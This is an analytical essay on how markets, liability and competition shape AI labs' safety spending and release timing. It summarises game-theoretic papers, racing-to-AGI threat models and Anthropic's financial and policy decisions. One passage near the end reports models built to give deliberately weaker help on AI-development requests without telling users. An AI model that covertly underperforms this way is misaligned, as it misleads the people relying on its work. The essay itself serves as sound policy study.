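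If the safeguard costs the lab $300,000 per customer, it would do more than three times as much good as it costs. But the insurer will pay at most $50,000 for it, so a lab that cares only about profit won't provide it. Such a lab also wouldn't provide the safeguard at any other cost between $50,000 and $1 million, even though it would do more good than it costs. A perfect public rating wouldn't raise the safeguard's value to the insurer above $50,000, but liability or compulsory insurance could make the insurer or the lab pay for more of the harm.

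The insurer bears 5% of the harm in this example. It may bear none if a stranger uses the same lab's model to attack a hospital. A catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic would hurt the insurer too, but it would still have little reason to pay for a safeguard. Suppose the pandemic would cost the lab's 100,000 business customers $10 billion in total, and a safeguard would lower its chance by a tenth of a percentage point. The safeguard is worth $10 million to the customers together but only $100 to each, and each gets the same protection whether or not it pays.

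Changing suppliers doesn't solve this. An insurer that moves to a lab with better protection against misuse leaves the more dangerous model on sale to everyone else, so its risk from a pandemic hardly changes. By contrast, an insurer that moves to a lab whose agents delete fewer files benefits immediately.

Buyers pay for some protection of outsiders without intending to, because some safeguards protect both groups. Suppose that training an agent to respect its permissions saves an insurer that uses it $400,000 a year in accidents, and also makes the agent less likely to break into other people's systems. The insurer will cover the lab's $300,000 cost for its own benefit, and outsiders will be safer without paying anything. How much protection outsiders get from the market depends largely on this overlap.

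Safeguards that stop a model from helping with chemical weapons do little for buyers, yet the leading labs spend money on them. In Gray Swan's tests, single attempts to get such help succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Law, public reputation and the labs' own convictions are more likely reasons for these safeguards than what customers will pay, and all of them can keep labs safer than the market alone would.

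### How a lab and its customers share the work

A lab's customer is often a company that builds the model into a service of its own, and both can work on making it safe. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to work out how much each will spend. The paper's example is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots run on the same model. A chatbot might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine. The lab bears none of this cost directly. The companies act in the following order:

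1. The lab decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. Each agency negotiates separately with the lab over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to do for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

An agency's cost of serving one traveller, before the fee, is

*c* = *a* + *b/n*^*β*

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety data behind the chatbot, and *a* is the cost of serving a traveller with a perfectly trained model. Accidents add an extra cost, which is *b* when *n* is 1 and falls as *n* grows, at a rate set by *β*. If *a* is $10, *b* is $8 and *β* is 0.5, the total cost per traveller is $18 when *n* is 1, $10.80 when *n* is 100 and $10.08 when *n* is 10,000. The first 99 units of added data save $7.20 per traveller, and the next 9,900 save only 72 cents.

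The lab and the agencies both contribute to *n*. An agency's own data fits its work better, so Tsoy gives the lab's data less weight by raising the number of the lab's examples to a power between zero and one. With a power of 0.5, 10,000 of the lab's examples help an agency as much as 100 of its own. But the lab's examples help every agency at once.

Each agency has a target beyond which more data would cost more than it saves, and it adds whatever is needed to reach that target after the lab's contribution. If the target is 400 and the lab supplies the equivalent of 100, the agency adds 300. If the lab supplies 500, the agency adds nothing. The lab's work therefore replaces the agencies' own work at first, and raises overall safety only once it exceeds their target.

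Competition makes the agencies aim for more safety data than would maximise their joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, and it counts that business as a gain even though its rivals lose it. Suppose five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from zero to one). Tsoy's formulas imply that a small cost reduction is worth about 2.3 times as much to the agency that achieves it as to the whole industry, including the lab. With *β* equal to 1, each agency aims for about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit.

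This isn't necessarily too much safety, because travellers benefit when agencies' costs fall. In this example, the agencies still aim slightly below the level that would be best for companies and travellers together, but they would aim above it if their services were more alike. Adding more agencies lowers each one's safety target, because each sells and earns less.

The lab, meanwhile, may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement would cost the lab $500,000 and be worth $100,000 to each of eight agencies. If the lab can raise each agency's fee by half of that agency's gain, it would collect an extra $400,000, so it wouldn't make the improvement. Together the agencies would gain $800,000 and could afford to pay for it, but each negotiates alone. With 12 agencies, the lab would collect an extra $600,000 and make the improvement.

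In Tsoy's model, the lab also invests more in safety if it charges a flat subscription rather than a fee per token. A per-token fee makes each booking more expensive for the agency, which reduces the profit that the agency and the lab can share. If this carries over to real contracts, OpenAI's decision to bill some Enterprise customers by the token weakens its reason to invest in safety.

### Minimum standards and subsidies

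Tsoy uses the model to compare several kinds of regulation. If the law requires finished chatbots to be safer than the agencies would choose, the agencies do more work, and the lab does at least as much as before. If the law sets a standard for the lab's model instead, the agencies may do less, but overall safety doesn't fall. If either standard is too strict, agencies give up on AI or the lab leaves the market. While the agencies are still adding their own data, a moderate standard for the lab can increase the industry's profit, because it gets the lab to do work that the agencies wanted but couldn't arrange to pay for.

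A subsidy raises overall safety only if it goes to the right company. While the agencies are still adding their own data, subsidising them raises the total, but subsidising the lab mainly replaces work the agencies would have done. Once the lab does all the work, only a subsidy to the lab helps. Fines for accidents encourage everyone to invest in safety but reduce profits. In the model, moving an existing liability from the agencies to the lab changes only the fee, because the lab passes the cost back to them.

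These results depend on assumptions that remove some of the hardest problems. When the companies in the model negotiate, they all know how safe the lab has made the chatbot. If the agencies couldn't tell, the fee would not depend on the lab's safety work, and the lab would have no reason to do it. Harm to outsiders matters only if it costs an agency money. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce standards perfectly. The model covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more training, not catastrophes.

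The main model has only one lab, so it can't show whether labs compete on safety. In an appendix, Tsoy considers several labs whose customers can't easily switch, and concludes that competition lowers the labs' fees without changing how much they invest. But these labs find their customers before deciding how much to invest, so none can win business by being safer. Tsoy also suggests that total safety work would generally be lower if the agencies used an open-weight model, since no lab would do work that benefits all the agencies.

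*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a less reassuring result about standards. In the paper's analysis, a lab first makes its AI model safe to some degree, and a specialist company then improves the model for a particular use. The two companies agree in advance how to share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

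Suppose each point of safety brings in $10,000, which the two companies split equally, and a company that raises safety by *x* points spends $100 × *x*². Each company stops at 25 points, because a 26th would cost it $5,100 and its share of the revenue would be only $5,000. The product reaches 50 points, and each company makes a profit of $187,500.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's product, which is already at 50 points of safety, to reach at least 45. The lab can now do no safety work and leave all 45 points to the specialist. The specialist still makes $22,500, so it stays in business. The lab makes $225,000, more than before, and the product's safety falls to 45 points.

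Standards for both companies can prevent this. If the lab must reach 30 points and the finished product 60, each company adds 30 points and makes $210,000. Both earn more than they would without regulation, and the product is safer. Neither would have added that much voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half of the revenue.

Tsoy's model doesn't produce this backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the effect to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the fee negotiation seems especially important. In Tsoy's model, the lab negotiates after doing its safety work, so it can charge an agency more if that work has saved the agency some of what the law requires. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the lab has already agreed its share, so it gains nothing by making the specialist's work easier. A large insurer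 that negotiates its contract after a trial is closer to Tsoy's agencies, while a small software company that pays a fixed price per token, however much checking it has to do, is closer to the specialist.

### Newcomers with less to lose

A strict standard for the most prominent labs can also make it easier for less careful ones to compete. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company that faces more public and regulatory scrutiny than a newcomer. Each company has a limited amount of training data to divide between performance and safety, which partly conflict. The newcomer can tolerate more safety failures before its reputation suffers, so it can use more of its data for performance.

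The newcomer can therefore match the established company's performance with less data. It needs only a finite amount even if the established company has unlimited data, because the safety limit still holds back the established company's performance. In one range of a setting based on language models, multiplying the established company's data by 10,000 multiplies the data the newcomer needs by only 1,000. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as the two safety limits get closer. Halving the difference between them multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, and by more when the difference is already small.

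Jagadeesan and colleagues study who can enter the market, not what buyers would pay for safety. Still, their model shows how reputation can put a careful lab at a disadvantage. Public scrutiny makes the lab safer, but if buyers care mostly about performance, that scrutiny also helps a rival that attracts less attention.

Tsoy assumes instead that more safety training never makes a model less useful. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, because the agency and the traveller both want correct advice. It fits poorly with safeguards against misuse, which sometimes block legitimate work. A newcomer that doesn't filter biology questions could win over a legitimate laboratory even if its model is slightly weaker than Fable 5.2, at least until regulators or the press start to hold the newcomer to the same standard as Fable's developer.

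## How competition for customers affects the timing of releases

The last step in the argument is that a lab can lose customers to its rivals by delaying a release. If companies rarely switch assistants once they have integrated one, the lab that releases first can sign them and keep them, even if a rival releases a better-tested model a few months later. Whether an early release is worthwhile depends on how much profit those customers bring and how much the lab loses by releasing early.

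### A two-lab example

Suppose two labs have each finished training a model that companies could use to run agents. Each lab can release its model now or spend another six months testing it. Each earns 10 if both wait, but only 7 if both release early, because their models fail more often and they have to pay for repairs and refunds. If only one lab releases early, it takes some customers from the other, and the profit from those customers is *a*.

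| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | 10 | 10 − *a* |
| Lab releases early | 7 + *a* | 7 |

If the rival waits, the lab earns 10 by waiting and 7 + *a* by releasing early. If the rival releases early, the lab earns 10 − *a* by waiting and 7 by releasing early. Releasing early earns the lab *a* − 3 more in both cases, so if *a* is more than 3, both labs release early. Each then earns 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited.

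Integration matters because *a* depends on how long the customers won by an early release stay. Suppose the early lab signs companies that would otherwise have chosen its rival, and earns a profit of 1 a year from them. If they all leave after a year for the rival's better-tested model, *a* is 1 and both labs wait. If they stay for five years because moving their agents would cost too much, *a* is 5 and both labs release early.

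An early lab can also keep more of this profit than suppliers do in the standard model of switching costs. Those suppliers give up the profit in discounts as they compete for customers, whereas a lab that is alone on the market for six months has no competitors' discounts to match.

The labs may show more restraint if they face the same choice with every new model. Suppose *a* is 4 and each lab waits only if the other has always waited before. A lab that releases without waiting earns 11 instead of 10 this time, but 7 instead of 10 each time after that, so it has good reason to wait unless it cares very little about the future. This works only if there are still plenty of customers to win in later rounds. If most companies choose their agent supplier this year and stay for a decade, the threat of a race next year will do little to deter a lab from releasing early.

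The size of *a* has to be measured empirically, and it must vary a great deal by type of work. It is probably small for requests that a router can send to another lab's model, and large for an agent that settles claims. At a company that uses several labs' models, a lab that releases early may secure only one department's work.

### Releasing a model that may be unsafe

The example assumes a lab knows how much harm an early release would do, but a lab usually doesn't know how dangerous its model is. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) account for this uncertainty in *AI Safety and Competition*. They list several sources of first-mover advantage, the extra profit a firm gains by releasing before its rivals. One is switching costs, which they argue grow as AI becomes embedded in workflows and agents learn their users' habits. They also list user data that improves the model, strong internal models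 that speed up work on the next one, and the rising cost of training, which limits how many labs the market can support.

Their model has two labs and two periods. Each lab's AI model is unsafe with some probability, and an unsafe AI model causes a catastrophe in the period when the lab releases it. The lab then pays for part of the damage and withdraws the AI model, which does no more harm. A lab that doesn't release in the first period uses that period to test its AI model. The test never raises a false alarm, but it can miss an unsafe AI model. The labs build their AI models in similar ways, so if one is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. If only one lab releases in the first period and its AI model proves safe, that lab keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

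In a hypothetical example, a lab with the market to itself earns $100 million per period from a safe model, while an unsafe one costs it $1 billion in liability. If the model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, releasing it untested loses $10 million on average in the first period (0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $1 billion). Now suppose there are two labs, which split profits and losses equally when both are on the market. Suppose also that tests are perfect and that the two labs' models are either both safe or both unsafe. Each lab expects to earn $45 million if both wait and $40 million if both release early.

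| Share the early lab keeps | If the rival waits: release early, or wait | If the rival releases early: release early, or wait | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $39.5m or $45m | $40m or $40.5m | Both wait |
| 58% | $42.2m or $45m | $40m or $37.8m | Both wait, or both release early |
| 65% | $48.5m or $45m | $40m or $31.5m | Both release early |

In the bottom row, both labs release early even though they would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. A modest advantage is enough to cause it in this example, where the early lab keeps 65% of the market.

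In the middle row, a lab releases early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by fear of missing out. This is partly because a lab releasing alone bears the whole expected loss of $10 million, while two labs releasing together bear $5 million each. Both labs would prefer to wait, and they will if each is confident the other is waiting. A credible rumour of a rival's launch could make both release early.

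A race is also more likely when the labs' models are similar, because the models then tend to be safe or unsafe together. A lab with a safe model will probably face a rival that also has one, so a head start is worth more. If the risks are unrelated, the rival's model will sometimes be unsafe, and the early lab would have had the market to itself even without a head start.

Choi and colleagues point out that some of the early lab's advantage may be a reward for safety. A lab still on the market in the second period has shown that its model is safe, while a newcomer's model usually still carries some risk. A cautious bank might choose the established model for that reason, without being locked in. But the early lab showed that its model was safe by exposing the public to it when it might have been dangerous.

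### When labs wait for somebody else to go first

Competition can also make labs release later than would maximize their combined profit. When both models carry the same risk, a lab that waits can learn from its rival's release whether its own model is safe, without bearing the damage if it isn't.

In another version of the example, the models have a 12% chance of being unsafe, each lab's test misses one unsafe model in five, and a lab that releases early keeps only 55% of the market. Each lab would earn $28 million if both released early and $22.4 million if both waited. If only one waited, it would earn $39.6 million and its rival $16.4 million. Each lab therefore earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and together earn $11.2 million less than if both had released early.

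Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for the labs' profits. Early release exposes the public to a 12% chance of catastrophe. If both labs wait and test, the chance is about 4.3% (0.12 × (1 − 0.8²)), because an unsafe model reaches the market only if at least one of the two tests misses it. Choi and colleagues find that society does best when neither lab releases early, if the harm from a catastrophe is large enough and the second period doesn't matter much more than the first.

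Stronger lock-in removes this protection. If a lab that released early kept 80% of the market instead of 55%, its rival would earn only $17.6 million by waiting. Both labs would release early, their combined profit would rise, and the public would face the 12% risk.

In their general analysis, Choi and colleagues set a lab's liability equal to its profit from a safe model and find three regimes. When the chance that a model is unsafe is just over one half, the main danger is a race to the bottom. At higher risk, labs may release later than would maximize their joint profit. Once the chance exceeds about 73%, no lab releases early, and none would even if the labs cooperated. The risk level at which the race regime ends depends on the strength of the first-mover advantage. At a 60% chance, for example, the race regime applies only if an early lab keeps more than 75% of the market.

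The regimes show which problem can arise, but whether it does also depends on how good the tests are and how similar the models are. They are also based on the assumption that labs settle on the better outcome when two are possible. Including races driven by fear of missing out would make the problem considerably more common. The probabilities are so high because liability is so low. With liability at ten times the profit, as in the examples above, an untested release loses money on average once the risk exceeds about 9%.

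### What liability can and can't fix

A lab decides when to release by comparing its own profit with its own liability. Society also has to count the benefit to customers beyond what they pay (consumer surplus) and the harm for which nobody compensates the victims. Choi and colleagues show that a single lab with no rival will choose the socially best release date when

uncompensated harm ÷ liability = consumer surplus ÷ profit

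Suppose a safe model earns the lab $100 million and is worth another $300 million to its customers, while an unsafe one does $8 billion of damage. The condition holds if the lab has to pay for $2 billion of the damage, because the remaining $6 billion is three times what the lab pays, just as the customers' $300 million is three times what the lab earns. The lab then receives a quarter of the benefit and pays for a quarter of the harm, so it weighs them in the right proportion. It will release too readily if it pays less than $2 billion, and will hold back a model worth releasing if it pays more.

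With two labs, this condition only makes their joint interest match society's, and each lab can still gain by taking customers from the other. Even if the $1 billion liability in the 65% example met the condition exactly, both labs would still release early. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend reducing first-mover advantages, for instance through public support for open-weight models, and making labs' technology less alike. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they think governments may need to regulate releases directly.

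Some of the model's assumptions favour early release. It assumes that a lab can withdraw a dangerous AI system before it does more harm, which would be impossible if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights. It also assumes that labs are identical and can't spend more to make their systems safer. Tsoy's model includes that spending, but labs in it can't choose when to release, so neither model shows how a lab would divide its effort between safety work and speed.

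### The race for a decisive capability

Labs may also race because they expect the first sufficiently powerful AI to give its owner a lasting advantage over everyone else. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early formal model of this race, in which each team has a reason to skimp on safety precautions to finish first. The danger can increase with the number of teams and the hostility between them, especially if risk-taking affects who wins more than skill does. The teams aren't competing for customers, and the argument holds whether or not a company could later change supplier.

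In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

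They also identify a critical number of companies, below which each company can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, the extra resources can make development safer.

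In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies a similar race, using an illustrative scenario rather than forecasts. Three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that reaches the goal sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three.

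In Gan's calculation, labs that race spend half of their computing power on this research, arrive after 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, assumed the 50% share of computing power, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it doesn't show that the labs are in one.

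Gan's three labs go faster than the common rule would allow because each wants the prize and each counts only a third of the danger its research creates, since the other two bear the rest. Removing the contest for the prize first would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is about 91% of the possible improvement. But if each lab already counted all of the danger it created, removing the contest would account for only 39% of the improvement. The two figures average 65%, and that average falls to 44% if the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

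### Whether one lab's restraint slows the others

According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all the companies better off.

Gan finds a much smaller effect, so one lab's caution may help, but far less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. When the prize is small compared with what each lab stands to lose, rivals can respond to one lab's modest slowdown by speeding up.

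A lab's rivals may respond more strongly if they can watch each other and change course. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes these remarks and distinguishes two situations. When the danger is low compared with the profit from a better model, each lab wants to continue regardless of what its rival does. When the danger is high, each lab wants to stop if and only if the other stops. Labs in the second situation need assurance that their rivals will stop too, more than they need different incentives.

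Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two labs speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, at a fraction *g* of the labs' maximum speed. When the more advanced lab gets ahead of safety research, both labs face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A lab's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own capability advances and shrinks at a rate *β* as its rival's does. What the labs do depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single average hazard rate:

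- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the labs can't sustain a safe pace, because racing is worth more to them even if both do it.
- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace is still an equilibrium, but racing at full speed whatever happens is not.

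With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the boundary above which the danger makes slowing down worthwhile is 0.5 if both labs slow down and 1 if only one does. The second boundary is higher because a lab that slows down alone loses its position as well as the growth the two labs would have had together. Faster progress in safety research lowers both boundaries, so slowing down becomes worthwhile at lower levels of danger.

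In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose labs learn about each other's progress only when an AI system comes out, six months after its development. With *g* = 0.5, a lab that secretly raced for those six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could react. At intermediate levels of danger, the labs can keep to a safe pace only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator inside each lab to report on AI systems before their release.

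Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. This is probably because the teams choose how careful to be only once, so a team that learns it is slightly behind can only respond by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's labs can instead use the same information to reward restraint and punish a breach. Even then, transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a lab that stops can't start again, getting news faster can tempt each lab to wait for the other to stop first.

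A race for customers is easier to monitor than a race to build more capable models. Rivals can see when a lab puts a model on sale and can respond within weeks, but outsiders may not know how capable the lab's unreleased models are.

### Would easier switching slow either race?

The models differ in what the labs compete for, so they have different implications for a policy that made changing supplier easier. None tests such a policy directly, so the last column of the table is partly inference.

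| Model | What labs compete for | What they choose | Likely effect of easier switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Customers | When to release | Fewer early releases |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The first very powerful AI | How careful to be | Little or none |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | AGI | Speed or safety | Little or none |
| Gan | Commercial leadership after a breakthrough | How much research to do | Slower, if customers can leave the winner |
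| Fudenberg and Koh | Profit from better models | How fast to develop | Could go either way |

Easier switching should slow the race for customers, because it lowers *a* in the two-lab example and the share an early lab keeps in Choi and colleagues' model. But an early lab would still have some advantage, since it would collect user data and could use its own models to speed up research. If those advantages alone made early release worthwhile, labs would race even if companies could change supplier without expense or effort.

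Gan models a commercial contest whose prize comes after the breakthrough, leaving out what labs earn from customers before then. Arriving first matters less if customers can later switch to another lab's model. If easier switching halved the importance of arrival dates, research would fall from 50% to about 8% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. But this requires customers to be able to leave a lab that has just built the most capable AI in the world, and today's connectors and contracts may have little effect on whether they can.

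In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, profit depends on how capable the labs' models are now, not on which lab signed a customer first. Easier switching could make profit depend more on capability, because companies would move to the best model more quickly. If it raised *α* from 2 to 3 and *β* from 1 to 2, with *g* still at 0.5, the upper boundary would rise from 1 to 1.5. Racing at full speed would then be possible at a hazard of 1.2, where it was previously ruled out. Lock-in can therefore reduce the pressure to race on labs that already have customers, since they don't lose them each time a rival pulls ahead.

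The two races also affect each other through money. Profits from loyal customers can pay for the computing power that a lab needs to pursue more capable models, so weaker lock-in might slow that pursuit. The effect would be smaller for a lab whose investors were willing to pay instead.

A lab has to release its model to win customers, but it can gain a decisive capability by keeping its best model private and using it for research. A lab that delays a release gives up some early customers, but it may still be developing its next model just as fast.

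## What AI labs have done under commercial pressure

If labs lose customers by waiting, their conduct should show some sign of it. Anthropic had to describe this trade-off in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, published in October 2026. It said that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises and that it could lose customers after a safety lapse. It also warned that delays "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

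Anthropic therefore thinks that a reputation for safety helps its business but that the time safety takes can hurt it. Neither statement is strong evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't sue them later for leaving one out. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. That is a reason to hurry, but it has little to do with workflow integration.

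### What a six-week delay puts at risk

Over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from model versions it had released in the previous six months, so even a short delay in releasing a new model could affect its revenue.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended prospectus put Anthropic's revenue from July to September at $16,956 million, slightly above an earlier figure of $16.8 billion. That averages about $7.7 billion every six weeks (42 of the quarter's 92 days). About 80% of that, or $6.2 billion, came from recent versions, so a release six weeks late would cost Anthropic at most that much revenue over those six weeks, at the third quarter's level of sales.

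The bound assumes that customers would buy nothing in place of the missing version. In practice, most would keep using the version they have, so the delay might only stop Anthropic's revenue from growing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew by 47% over the quarter. At a steady rate, revenue would grow by about 19% in six weeks and average about 9% above its starting level over that period.

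| Effect of a release six weeks late | Revenue lost in those six weeks |
|---|---|
| Customers buy nothing in place of recent versions | $6.2 billion |
| Customers keep buying as before, but revenue stops growing | $0.7 billion |

Even the lower figure may be too high, because not all of Anthropic's growth comes from new models. The lost profit would also be smaller than the lost revenue, since a lab that answers fewer requests needs less computing power. On these assumptions, a six-week delay costs roughly as much as the price cuts and contractual discounts that reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

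The bound leaves out revenue lost after the six weeks. Some customers might sign with a rival during the delay and stay there for years. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, which means that customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. About 250 customers account for more than $10 million of revenue each. If a delay led a few companies of that size to choose OpenAI as the supplier for their agents, the eventual loss could be much larger than $0.7 billion.

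Anthropic's spending commitments have also made it more dependent on growth. It has committed to spend about $895 billion over the coming years, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can afford a six-week delay, though several quarters without growth would be much harder to afford.

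### The safeguard that corporate customers changed

The clearest example of customers influencing a safety measure is the dispute over Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* introduced the rule, which took effect on every platform on June 9, 2026. It changed nothing for consumers, whose data Anthropic already kept, but it overrode the zero-retention agreements that banks, hospitals and other cautious customers had negotiated.

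Twelve weeks later, Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers and announced the replacement, which keeps the data in the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic developed the new system with more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, healthcare and law, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). In late November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep requests and answers on their own servers.

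Mowshowitz partly blames the rule for Anthropic's slower growth and notes that the prospectus discusses the issue. Any sales Anthropic lost over the rule were lost because of a safety measure, but the number can't be determined from the timing alone. Growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the rule was in force for about two-thirds of the third quarter. But Anthropic also cut prices in that period, and no company of its size can keep growing by 144% a quarter. Monthly sales to banks and hospitals before and after September 1 would be much better evidence.

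The rule also protected customers to some extent. Anthropic wanted to catch attackers who had stolen its corporate customers' login details, which is difficult without monitoring. Customers with zero-retention agreements evidently cared more about keeping their data private than about this protection, as the surveys of buyers suggest.

Competition seems to have produced a better design in the end, since customers can now have both confidentiality and monitoring. But a lab with no rivals might have kept the old rule until the new system worked.

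User complaints led Anthropic to change another safeguard in June. Its new models had been built to recognise requests for help with developing advanced language models, and to give less effective help without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry" when people found this in the models' documentation. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but kept the limits, which Willison wanted it to drop. Visible limits are easier to work around, but secretly bad answers are a reliability problem for any company that pays for them.

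### Promises that depend on competitors

The labs' published safety policies show a different pressure, which comes from rivals' models more than from customers' demands. OpenAI's policy is its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs before release according to how dangerous its capabilities are. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause for the case in which another lab releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, on several conditions:

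- It must confirm that the rival's release has really happened.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must announce the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The clause gives OpenAI permission but doesn't show that the company has ever weakened anything. A footnote in Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision since October 2024.

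Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, the company promised to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves much of what it used to promise unconditionally into the second group. In return, Anthropic committed to publishing regular reports on the risks its models pose. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

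The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has analysed the practice behind these clauses, which is to judge a model's risk relative to what competitors already offer. This reasoning is sometimes sound. If a rival sells a model that will help anybody write malicious software, a criminal blocked by OpenAI's safeguards can use that model instead. The safeguards then prevent little harm but still inconvenience legitimate customers.

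But every lab can reason this way. Suppose five labs have strong safeguards and one drops its own. Each of the other four can then truthfully say that relaxing its safeguards would add little risk. If all four do so, criminals can choose from five unprotected models, and the first lab would achieve almost nothing by restoring its safeguards. OpenAI's last condition limits the damage by requiring a lab to stay more protective than its rival, but the least careful lab still determines how far the others may go.

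The argument also works badly for loss of control, where one lab's carelessness is no reason to think another's matters less. A criminal needs only one unprotected model, so a second adds little, but each AI system that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger. If two labs each run a 1% risk of such an accident in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 2%.

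Neither revision is evidence that customers asked for weaker safeguards. A lab that never sold anything could have made the same argument if it feared that less careful developers would reach a dangerous capability first. Customers may matter indirectly, since sales pay for the computing power a lab needs to stay in that race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks more acute. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, whatever other labs did. He also wanted common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but argued that these required industry-wide coordination.

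The revised policy may soon be tested. Rijo reports that in November Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which would trigger extra safety requirements.

### What refusing the Pentagon cost

The US government has put pressure on Anthropic both as a buyer and as a regulator. As a buyer, it wanted fewer limits, so that the military could use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because this would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had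 retaliated against it for its speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic lost an important buyer over a limit that protected other people. This goes further than the first step of the argument, which is that buyers give safety little weight. A buyer that doesn't care about misuse will still take a safe model if it is the best one, but this buyer wanted the limits removed. Improving Claude's performance would not have settled the dispute, and a competitor that accepted the buyer's terms could take the work.

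Other customers could have left. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses" from these events. It also warned that customers might delay purchases, go without its products or demand extra protections in their contracts.

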